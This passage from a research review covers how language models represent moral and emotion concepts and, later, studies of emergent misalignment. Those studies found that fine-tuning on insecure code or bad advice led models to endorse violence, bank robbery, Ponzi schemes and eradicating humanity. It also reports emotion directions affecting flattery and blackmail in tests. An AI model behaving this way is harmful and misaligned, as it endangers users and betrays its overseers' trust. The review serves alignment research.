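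Let s be how strongly the network's internal activity separates squares from circles. Let x be how strongly the inputs separate them, and y how strongly the correct answers do. If the output layer is always the best one for the current activity, then

ds/dt = 2γsxy / (1 + γs)²

where t is training time and γ is a constant. Growth is slow at first, because s is small, and slows again once s is large. Given the same starting point, the time needed to reach a certain strength is inversely proportional to x × y.

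Suppose x is 4 and y is 1 for shape, and x is 1 and y is 2 for colour. The products are 4 and 2, so the network learns shape in half the time, even though the correct answers depend more on colour. If the answers didn't depend on colour at all, y would be 0 and the network would never strengthen the distinction between colours, however vivid they were.

The formula has no term for whether a distinction is physical or abstract, so abstractness can matter only by changing x or y. In photographs, fair and unfair treatment may look almost the same, which makes x small. In text, "betrayed" and "greeted" are different words and are followed by different text, so both x and y can be large. Descriptions of lying to protect someone and lying to humiliate them share most of their words, which should make x smaller. This fits the order in OLMo-2 only loosely, since a language model must also combine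 words across several layers.

Yang and colleagues use "abstraction" to mean that, in a network's representations, the step from circle to square points the same way for red shapes as for blue ones. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two steps, so even a concrete concept like "square" can score a perfect 1. An abstract concept like "fair" would score low if the step from unfair to fair pointed in different directions in stories about work and stories about families, and a probe trained on the work stories would then do badly on the family ones.

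In the simple network, the final score is

(1 − √(ab)) / (1 + √(ab))

Here a measures how much the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to how much they depend on shape alone, and b measures the same for the answers. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.08, √(ab) is 0.2 and the final score is 0.67. When ab is below 1, the score rises above its final value during training and then falls back. So a concept's direction can become less consistent across contexts while the network is still improving at its task.

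The theory's main tests on image networks concerned these scores, not the speed of learning. The idea that strength in the inputs and answers determines learning speed in a large language model is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one.

### Abstractness, frequency and usefulness

Some evidence from fully trained models suggests that concrete concepts are easier to learn. *The Curious Case of Visual Grounding* (2025) measured how tightly words from the same category cluster, with a maximum score of 1. In a BERT model trained only on text, concrete categories averaged 0.52 and abstract ones 0.34. A model trained only on speech showed a slight difference the other way, with 0.50 for concrete and 0.54 for abstract. However, a tight cluster needn't have formed early, and abstract categories may simply be looser.

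The evidence for frequency is much stronger, both for single words and for words that occur together. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that, throughout training, how clearly a model represents a relation such as country and capital is closely tied to how often the paired terms, such as France and Paris, occur together in its training text. If moral concepts are similar, a model should quickly learn that betrayal is wrong, because people often write about betrayal and wrongness together, and take longer to learn moral judgements that people seldom put into words.

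The role of usefulness for prediction is less certain. The simple network's formula implies that usefulness matters, but in ordinary text it is hard to separate from frequency, because knowing about a common word improves more predictions than knowing about a rare one.

So abstractness itself probably doesn't slow language models' learning much, at least for common words. There is less evidence about concepts such as justice, because a fair test would have to compare abstract and concrete words that are equally common and have similar numbers of meanings.

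Invented words make this kind of control easier. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) took facts about 500 concrete and 500 abstract concepts, replaced the concepts' names with made-up ones, and trained existing language models on these facts. The models learned some concepts much better than others, and they learned a concept less well alongside similar ones. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.58 when it learned a concept together with the most closely related concepts, and 0.76 when it learned it with the least related ones. This effect could slow the learning of similar moral concepts, such as fairness, justice and equality, but it could equally slow the learning of similar physical categories, such as dogs, wolves and foxes.

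None of the four main findings compares the abstract concepts with the concrete ones, although the data would allow it. The models had already learned the real concepts, so they may only have had to learn a new name for "dog" or "love". Training a model from scratch on text in which the abstract and concrete concepts are equally frequent would avoid this problem. If the model still learned the concrete ones first, that would be good evidence that abstractness itself slows learning.

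## Moral and emotional concepts inside models

A linear probe can distinguish moral sentences from neutral ones very early in a model's training, but this doesn't show how the model relates one moral concern to another. The model might represent cruelty, cheating and treason as three different things, or as three examples of bad behaviour. Psychologists disagree about a similar question in people, and their theories suggest patterns to look for inside a model.

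### Theories of moral judgement

According to Moral Foundations Theory, moral judgement rests on at least five concerns. Care is about suffering and cruelty, fairness about justice and cheating, loyalty about standing by one's group, authority about respect for leaders and traditions, and sanctity about purity and disgust. Some versions add liberty. In the theory, care and fairness protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into communities. If a model shares this grouping, its representation of cruelty should be closer to its representation of cheating than to that of disobedience.

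The theory of dyadic morality holds instead that nearly all moral judgements are based on perceived harm. On this view, people condemn flag-burning because they think it hurts someone. Another rival theory, morality-as-cooperation, derives seven moral domains from evolutionary game theory.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence from people. Questionnaires usually reveal several moral concerns rather than one, but these are correlated and don't fall into the two predicted groups in every society.

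### From short scenarios to directions

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues made an early claim that a language model's vectors contain a moral direction, which runs from wrong to right and fits people's judgements. A single direction can't show whether a model distinguishes cruelty from treason, so Yu and colleagues looked for five directions. They tested seven base models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the instruction-tuned version of each.

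The researchers started from a published set of one-sentence scenarios. In one about care, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. GPT-5 mini wrote more in the same style until each moral concern had at least 200, and human experts checked them. Another 216 scenarios describe breaches of social convention and serve as a non-moral comparison.

For each scenario, the researchers recorded the model's activity h at the last word or part of a word. They averaged h over the scenarios about one concern (A) and over the comparison scenarios (B), subtracted, and scaled the result to length 1:

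v = (mean of h over A − mean of h over B) / (length of that difference)

The score of a new text is v · h, which measures how far the model's activity on that text, h, lies along the direction v. Suppose that h has only two numbers, and that care scenarios average (3, 5) and breaches of convention average (0, 1). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A text at (2, 4) then scores 4.4 and a text at (1, 1) scores 1.4, so the first is more like the care scenarios.

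### Real posts from Reddit

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that human readers had labelled by moral concern. For each concern, they measured how far the scores of posts about it were from those of non-moral posts, in units of the typical spread within each group. In the seven base models, the separations ranged from 0.16 to 0.71. Authority had the highest median (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24).

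These effects are small. In the median base model, a post about authority scores higher than a non-moral post 61% of the time, and a post about loyalty does so 56% of the time, where chance is 50%. The directions do carry over to some extent from tidy one-sentence scenarios to real arguments on the internet. But they would misclassify a large share of the posts, so the claim that the models encode morality in a way "isomorphic to human judgment" is far too strong.

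Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because they come from the layer that best separated the posts, among those where moral posts scored higher than non-moral ones, as expected. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, non-moral posts scored higher in 33% of layers on average. A random direction could also beat 50% if its layer were chosen this way, since moral and non-moral posts differ in many other ways, such as how often they mention politics. The scores of random directions, with layers chosen the same way, would be a better baseline than 50%.

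### Base and instruction-tuned models

Instruction tuning changed the separations, but not in a consistent direction. At the layer that had worked best in the base model, it raised the separation for care by 0.35 in Llama 3.1 8B and for sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral 7B. In Qwen2.5 7B, it lowered all five separations, by 0.09 to 0.34. In Llama 3.1 70B, no separation changed by more than 0.14.

Qwen2.5 7B had the strongest moral directions of all the base models, averaging 0.59, and lost some of that separation after instruction tuning. So the distinctions can't come from instruction tuning, though it may still make them more orderly. With tuning, the share of reversed layers fell from 33% to 4% in one of the two Llama models and from 25% to 3% in the other.

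### Six probes

Reblitz-Richardson measured how six moral concerns, including liberty, relate to one another in three base models from the research institute Ai2. The study used one probe for each concern and the same matched pairs of moral and neutral sentences as the work on training checkpoints. A trained probe is a direction because it scores a sentence by multiplying each number in the model's activity by a weight, and these weights form a vector.

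In OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the probe directions for the six moral concerns averaged 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 75 degrees. They would be close to 1 if the model represented only whether a sentence is about morality, and close to 0 if the concerns had nothing in common. Reblitz-Richardson built probes in the same way for six non-moral distinctions, including tense, topic and sentiment, and their cosines averaged only 0.013.

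The moral directions therefore share something, but Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that it could be emotional charge rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral counterparts. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because all six moral concerns belong to one subject, while tense and topic have no reason to resemble each other. Six related non-moral concepts, such as six kinds of illness, might also share a good deal.

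The cosine also depends heavily on the comparison sentences. Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral categories with the same 40 neutral statements instead of sentences matched to each category, and this change alone raised the average cosine to 0.53, twice the moral figure.

Each probe learned from only 32 pairs, or 64 sentences. In OLMo-2 1B, a probe has 2,049 adjustable numbers, so it can separate almost any two groups of training sentences perfectly. The probes' perfect scores on new sentences are also weak evidence, because there were only 16 of these per concern, and a probe with a true accuracy of about 80% could get them all right. The directions were fairly stable in the later layers. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled pairs, the new directions nearly always had an average cosine similarity above 0.8 with the originals.

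The directions for moral concerns were much less stable when the sentences came from a different source. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written the original pairs, so Reblitz-Richardson also calculated directions from 30 scenarios written by people, five per concern. In the model with seven billion parameters, the two directions for the same concern had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different concerns within the original data, calculated the same way, had an average cosine of 0.41. The source of the sentences affected the directions more than the moral concern did. Part of the reason is that five scenarios give a noisy direction. The cosines were all positive, which Reblitz-Richardson takes as support, but I think their low values are mainly a reason not to read much into the exact angles.

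### The directions during training

Reblitz-Richardson also followed the six directions through the early checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B:

| Training step | Average cosine | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 2,000 | 0.31 | 87% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

According to the paper, the model first lays out the moral concerns and then strengthens them within that layout. The rise in cosine is weak evidence for this. When a probe barely works, its direction is mostly noise, and random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions are almost at right angles. The cosine would therefore rise as the probes improved, even if the underlying relations never changed. The later fall from 0.34 to 0.29 is more informative because accuracy hardly changed over that period. It suggests that the model slowly learns to distinguish the concerns after learning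 to recognise each one.

### Dilemmas

Another experiment used stories that set two concerns against each other. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of pain. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of the 15 pairs of concerns and measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane defined by the directions for those two concerns. The average at the best layers was about 12%, compared with 4% for pairs of concerns not involved in the dilemma.

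So a care–authority dilemma partly overlaps with care and with authority, about equally. The paper concludes that the other 88% mostly represents the conflict itself. This is a generous reading, because the dilemmas are short narratives while the single-concern sentences are plain statements, and the paper says this difference in style probably accounts for part of the remainder. A probe trained on equally long stories in which the nurse faces a practical problem instead of a moral one would help separate the two explanations.

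### The predicted groups

Neither paper found the grouping that Moral Foundations Theory predicts. Reblitz-Richardson's formal test can't rule that grouping out, because the test couldn't have reached statistical significance even if the predicted division had fitted best. Six concerns can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so luck would produce that result one time in ten, and researchers usually require one in twenty. But the predicted division never came close to fitting best. In OLMo-2 1B, it ranked no higher than fourth at any layer.

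The effect is small. For one middle layer, Reblitz-Richardson gives an average cosine of 0.265 for pairs of concerns within the same predicted group and 0.260 for pairs from different groups.

Yu and colleagues measured how well each model separates posts about one concern from posts about another. Their results for the 14 models agree with the cosines from that layer in some respects:

| Prediction of the theory | Yu and colleagues | Reblitz-Richardson |
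|---|---|---|
| Fairness is closer to care than to authority | True in 2 of 14 models | False (0.26 for care, 0.29 for authority) |
| Loyalty is close to authority | True in all 14 | True (0.33, the closest pair) |
| Sanctity is close to loyalty and authority | False in 12 of 14, where sanctity stands apart | Mixed (0.24 for loyalty, 0.30 for authority) |

The two papers' agreement about fairness and loyalty is some evidence for the finding, because they used different models, methods and test sentences. They differ on sanctity. Reblitz-Richardson reports that care and sanctity fell into the same cluster in 10 of 16 layers, perhaps because both involve protecting something vulnerable. Yu and colleagues found sanctity far from almost everything else.

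One proposed explanation for why fairness, loyalty and authority lie close together inside models is that training rewards compliance. This could explain why they are especially close in some instruction-tuned models, but it accounts less well for base models, which showed much the same pattern before any such training. A simpler possibility is that writers discuss all three in similar settings, such as workplaces, courts and governments.

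The missing groups are only weak evidence that the models' moral concepts differ from ours. The groups come from surveys and describe which concerns the same people tend to endorse, whereas the directions measure which descriptions resemble each other. People who like opera may also tend to like wine, but that doesn't make descriptions of opera and wine similar. The odd-one-out task would give a better comparison. Researchers could show people three scenarios about different concerns, ask which one belongs least, and check whether the models' distances predict the answers.

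The separate directions also don't refute the harm-based theory, though Yu and colleagues count them as support for several distinct moral concerns. Even if people condemn a traitor and a bully for the same reason, stories about them use different words and settings, so a model that predicts text needs to distinguish the stories.

### Emotions in Claude

Emotions offer a clearer human standard for comparison than moral concerns do. Psychologists have long described emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how much energy they involve). Joy, for example, is pleasant and energetic, while boredom is unpleasant and low in energy. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained as an assistant.

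The researchers had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, 205,200 in all. To find a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activity over that emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity found in emotionally neutral conversations, so that the directions would reflect general features of text less.

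The two main axes of the resulting map roughly match valence and arousal. To see whether the result depended on Anthropic's model, Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the procedure on a base version of Google's Gemma 2. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) did something similar with two smaller open models. These are the correlations between the axes and human ratings:

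| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus 8B and Gemma 4 E4B | 0.76 and 0.83 | at most 0.45 |

The match on valence is solid, and the gap between 0.81 and 0.72 could easily be chance because only 45 of the emotion words have human ratings. The match on arousal is less reliable. In the base model, it appeared only in late layers and with the full set of 171 emotions, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. In the two smaller models, it also depended on which model had written the stories, with correlations of up to 0.45 for Gemma's stories but below 0.21 for Apertus's.

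Valence and arousal also describe emotion only coarsely. Anger and fear are both unpleasant and intense, so a model could match people on both axes without separating the two emotions. In Claude and the base Gemma model, the two main axes account for only about 40% of the variation between emotions. Both models group the emotions into intuitive families, but in Gemma about a third of the emotions changed groups when Hollowell reran the sorting procedure from a different random start.

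### Vocabulary

A model could produce much of this layout from the words associated with each emotion. The stories avoid naming the emotion, but a sad story still tends to mention tears and funerals. To measure the vocabulary's contribution, Hollowell built the same map from Gemma's word vectors, before any layer had combined the words. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. So individual words convey much of the valence, but the model has to compute most of the arousal from how they are combined.

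Changing a single detail is a more convincing test. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who has taken a painkiller for back pain and varied only the dose, from safe to dangerous. Activity along several emotion directions changed with the dose. No word became more frightening, so the model must be responding to what the dose means. They also found the expected emotions in messages that never name them, such as one from a person who has lost their savings and received an eviction notice. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* reports a related control using input texts without emotion words.

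The moral experiments have no control as tight as the painkiller message. Yu and colleagues checked that the moral scenarios weren't uniformly more negative in wording than the breaches of convention. But the loyalty scenarios averaged 14.7 words, while the breaches of convention averaged 11.9. Although they call these lengths comparable, the difference is about 1.7 times the typical variation within a category. The loyalty direction may therefore partly encode sentence length, which wouldn't help identify loyalty on Reddit.

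Their SAE results also show how loosely a direction can relate to a concept. At each layer they sampled, they took the ten SAE features closest in direction to each moral direction. GPT-5.1 described what activated the features, and five experts in the theory checked its descriptions. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, some features linked to care respond to graphic accounts of suffering, as expected. But one linked to authority responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one linked to fairness responds to passages about the quality of medical studies. The researchers found no feature they could confidently link to loyalty, which they attribute to having searched only 50,000 documents.

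### Categories chosen in advance

Six probes learned to recognise sentences written for Moral Foundations Theory. Seven would probably do the same for the seven domains of morality-as-cooperation if someone wrote the sentences, so the probes' success doesn't show which theory describes the model better. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also clustered the model's activity on moral sentences without using the labels from Moral Foundations Theory. The best match between the clusters and the theory's categories scored 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The theory's distinctions are present in the model's activity, but they are a minor part of it.

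The categories, like people's ratings of how strongly a word relates to morality, reflect what a sentence is about more than whether it judges something right or wrong. A Reddit post can be labeled "fairness" for praising a fair decision or for complaining about an unfair one, so a model needs more than these categories to know what is fair. A direct test would use the same few words to describe a fair act and an unfair one. For example, dividing the profits equally is fair if two partners did the same work, but much less fair if one of them did nothing.

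All the moral sentences were in English, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to other languages or moral systems. This matters more for morality than for physical categories such as dogs and tables, because standards of loyalty and sanctity differ between societies. A direction that fits the judgements of English-speaking Reddit readers might fit those of people in Jakarta or Lagos much less well. Testing the same model on Indonesian or Yoruba posts labelled by local readers would show how much of the match is specific to one culture.

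### Steering

To test whether the moral directions affect what models do, Yu and colleagues added them to the models' activity as the models answered a moral questionnaire, rating their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. They limited the additions to 20% of the activity's typical size, because larger ones sometimes lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

For 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, there was a layer where the ratings rose steadily as the researchers added more of the direction. This is a weak test, because almost any smooth response looks like a straight line over a small range, and about half of all random directions would raise a rating. With dozens of layers to choose from, a random direction would often pass. It would be better evidence if the care direction raised agreement with statements about care more than with statements about loyalty.

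Based on the published slopes, the strongest addition would raise the rating by about 0.28 points in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.08 in its base version. For Mistral 7B, the figures are 0.52 and 0.03. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, with base models two to four times as easy to steer as tuned ones. Adding the ten related SAE features together had a larger effect than adding the direction in 17 of the 20 cases tested.

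Yu and colleagues also steered the models from authority towards care and gave them two other questionnaires. On one about general values, 76% of the changes went the way psychologists would predict, though several of the measures overlap. On a question about political views, the models should have become more liberal, but only four did, while six became more conservative and four barely changed. Yu and colleagues cite these results as evidence that steering along these directions also affects related values and political ideology, but the political result does not support this.

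Sofroniew and colleagues have stronger evidence that Claude uses its emotion directions. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Even without any intervention, the model preferred activities that activated the "blissful" direction (a correlation of 0.71) and avoided those that activated the "hostile" one (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score, a rating borrowed from chess, by 212 points on average, which on the usual Elo scale would turn an even chance of being chosen into about 77%. Adding the "hostile" direction lowered the score by 303 points, which would turn an even chance into about 15%.

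Sofroniew and colleagues tested 35 emotions. The emotions most closely linked to the model's preferences beforehand also changed those preferences most when their directions were added to the model's activity. Arbitrary directions would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But the additions were large, at half the typical size of the model's activity and across several layers, so the directions may matter less in ordinary use. The researchers also report that such directions affect how often Claude flatters users or resorts to blackmail in tests. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that all of this is evidence about concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues also don't claim that the model feels anything.

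### Learning without special moral training

The base models give fairly good evidence that a model can learn to recognise moral concerns just by predicting text. Yu and colleagues found traces of all five concerns in seven base models, and Reblitz-Richardson found all six in three more. Hollowell's result extends this to the pleasantness of emotions. In each case, though, an assistant such as Claude wrote most or all of the sentences used to define the directions, and assistants have been trained on values. The base models learned the distinctions by themselves, but the assistant's sentences influenced which distinctions the researchers looked for.

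There is much less evidence that base models use these concepts. Steering moved the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by less than a tenth of a point, and the experiments on Claude's preferences used a model that Anthropic had trained extensively.

It is also unclear whether moral concepts are harder to learn than others. Reblitz-Richardson's probes reached 100% on the moral distinctions and on all the non-moral ones, including tense and topic, so the sentences were too easy to reveal a difference.

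The phrase "without special moral training" also describes only what the developers did. The training text still contains many moral lessons, even if the developers didn't plan any of them, because many of the people who wrote it were trying to teach morality, in sermons, advice columns and children's books. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, Yu and colleagues found a feature linked to sanctity that responds to Christian moral education for children.

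## Whether moral concepts hold up under new training, new wording and optimisation

A language model can learn to recognise cruelty from sermons and advice columns, but developers rarely stop at training it to predict text. They also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reward it for answers that people approve of. Users then ask it the same moral question in many different words. Fine-tuning, rewards and rewording can each change how a model behaves without changing which distinctions it can make, so a change in behaviour alone doesn't show that the model has lost a moral concept.

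### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't mention the security flaw. Afterwards, the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity.

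Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so nonsense didn't count. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original misalignment rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

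In the most informative control, the insecure code was almost the same, but users requested it for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The flawed code therefore can't be the whole cause. The model seems to respond to what the examples imply about someone who hands over such code without a warning.

This control may not hold for smaller models. When Nadaf repeated it on Qwen2.5 14B, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for those trained on the course version. The first training step did change the probability of misaligned answers differently for the two versions, as expected, but the difference was small.

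Training on secure code gives a simpler baseline. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) reports that GPT-4o's average alignment score was 93 before fine-tuning, 96 after training on secure code and 68 after training on insecure code. For Qwen3, the scores were 93, 82 and 61, so about a third of its drop came from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

The effect isn't specific to code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, from health and law to car maintenance. Every set of bad advice made the model broadly misaligned, while the matching sets of good advice did not. When asked for ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurd advice.

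Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became misaligned to a similar degree. The bad advice therefore doesn't work only by weakening safety training. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is scored on its own answers, had the same effect when the scores favoured wrong answers. A score contains far less information than a written example of bad advice, which suggests that the training strengthened something general the model already had.

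Smaller open models behave similarly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four of them on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models gave misaligned answers 17–35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice in the same fields.

### A shared direction, up to a point

If a model has one broad concept of bad conduct, training it on different kinds of bad advice should change the same thing inside it. Soligo and colleagues tested this in 2025. As Wang and colleagues describe it, Soligo's team calculated a direction by subtracting a model's average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to a normal model made that model misaligned, and removing it from several differently trained models made them behave better. Directions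 from models trained on different bad advice mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8.

However, those models had all learned from advice in a similar question-and-answer form. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared a wider range of training data, including a set of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers also rewrote some of the advice and tastes as computer code with the same content.

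| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | OLMo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | OLMo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | Qwen | −0.12 |

These figures don't fit a single axis from good to bad conduct. The direction for bad medical advice is unrelated to the direction for insecure code, although both can hurt people. It is almost the same as the direction for a taste for out-of-tune recorders, which isn't immoral. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

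Changing the form of the training data without changing its content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts most like the training data. To test this, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data inside the model before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more malicious on nearer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and malice.

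The answer to a single prompt is harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues grouped the prompts into bins of up to 20 and correlated the averages, which removes much of the variation between prompts, and they reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the original models showed almost no correlation (−0.07), so the pattern comes from the fine-tuning.

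### Villains and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens characters the model has already learned from its training text. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and then steered the model with the features that had changed most. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. It was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and turning it down reduced the misalignment.

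Several of the other influential features respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice. After training on wrong answers, some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, also called themselves a "bad boy" or a similar character.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the search in their four open models. Turning up one feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, a higher rate than any of their fine-tuning produced. About a fifth of the features they selected had an effect, but random features almost never did. They then searched a million web documents for passages that activated the effective features, and found stories of villains, domination and people using others.

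Training on these stories alone did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the question-and-answer structure or the model-written phrasing matters.

Another experiment points to structure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on an online forum. The answers with the most negative votes caused broad misalignment, even though no language model had written them. The answers with the most positive votes also caused it, to a lesser degree, which suggests that part of the effect comes from training on forum posts regardless of their votes.

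Nadaf looked for a similar structure before any harmful training. He gave Qwen2.5 14B the same text twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded the difference in the model's activity. Because the text was identical, the difference reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped far more than they would by chance.

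Blocking this part of the model's activity while it trained on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking a random part with the same number of dimensions left them at 27.5%. Adding this activity to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The intervention may have removed the ability to portray any bad adviser, so we can't conclude that the broad and narrow behaviour are separable. Nadaf also used a model that already had instruction training, so a base model may not have the same structure.

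### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to be harmful only about medicine, or to be harmful about everything. Both would fit its training examples equally well, because all the examples are about medicine. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the general solution is more efficient and more stable than the narrow one, and a simplified model shows how this could happen.

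Suppose a model's tendency to give harmful answers depends on two internal numbers that both start at zero. One, g, affects every subject, and the other, m, affects only medicine. The tendency is 2g + m on medical questions and 2g on all others, with g counting double because much of the model's behaviour already depends on it. The training examples are all medical and require a tendency of 4.

The narrow solution is g = 0 and m = 4. But ordinary training changes each number in proportion to its effect, so g grows twice as fast as m, and training stops at g = 1.6 and m = 0.8. The tendency on medical questions is then the required 3.2 + 0.8 = 4, and on all other questions it is 3.2, so 80% of the trained effect also appears on subjects that were not in the training data. This solution also needs a smaller total change, √(1.6² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.8 instead of 4.

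In the simple model, adding examples of good advice about cooking or law would force 2g to be zero and leave only the narrow solution. Researchers have tried mixing in safe examples, and Domingues and colleagues report that defences of this general kind reduce emergent misalignment but don't eliminate it. This is probably because a real network has many overlapping numbers like g, and no finite set of examples covers every subject.

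Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by varying how the learning rate changed during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved meaningfully better elsewhere. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the schedules may have led to the same kind of solution.

A network learns the broad lesson easily only if it already has something like g. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this in a small artificial world, where researchers can control everything a network learns first. Earlier exposure to the bad version of the behaviour made little difference to how far it spread on an easy task, but on a harder task the spread seemed to depend on that exposure. If language models are similar, the villains in their original training text may help determine how a few thousand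 bad examples affect them.

### Bad conduct or bad characters

A broad concept of bad conduct would explain why training a model on wrong advice about cars leads it to praise crime, since both are bad. It would also explain the security-course control, where the flaws stayed the same but the conduct became acceptable. A stereotype of a character can explain both results too, because a villain would hide the flaw and a teacher would point it out.

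The recorder solos are evidence for the explanation based on stereotypes. No moral rule connects odd musical tastes with harmful advice, but stories often give unpleasant characters unpleasant tastes. The features for sarcasm also support this explanation, because sarcasm is a way of speaking that is sometimes cruel but often harmless.

Different training data can make models misbehave in different ways, which would be unexpected if they relied on a single concept of badness. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 sets of training data and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and hostility to humans. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code didn't count as broadly misaligned for writing malware. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often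 differed a good deal in which behaviours had changed. Wang and colleagues also found differences in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code led more often to talk of control and invading privacy, while training on bad advice led to more bad advice.

Different villains could produce different behaviour, so these results are less of a problem for the stereotype account. But Li and colleagues found that a model instructed to play an evil character was malicious however far the prompt was from any training data, whereas the fine-tuned models' malice depended on that distance. Fine-tuning therefore does not simply switch the model from one character to another. Costa and Vicente suggest that it also damages the model's ability to play characters, since their models gave cruder and less consistent answers when playing 100 different people.

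On balance, stereotypes of characters explain more of the results than a single general concept of bad conduct does, and similarity to the training data explains some of the rest. Stereotypes still require some moral knowledge. A model that groups the hidden security flaw with bank robbery must represent something the two have in common, since they share few words.

Researchers could test more clearly whether models generalise from conduct or from stereotypes by using characters whose manner doesn't match their conduct. They could train one copy of a model on consistently sound advice from a rude, sarcastic doctor, and another on subtly dangerous advice from a charming one. If the model generalises from conduct, only the charming doctor should make it harmful on other subjects, but if it generalises from stereotypes, the rude doctor might do so as well.

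### Recognising harm while causing it

A model that recommends robbery may have lost the ability to tell harmful advice from harmless advice, or it may recognise the harm and recommend robbery anyway. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each fine-tuned on a different kind of harmful data. They showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative and asked which of the two it was more likely to have written.

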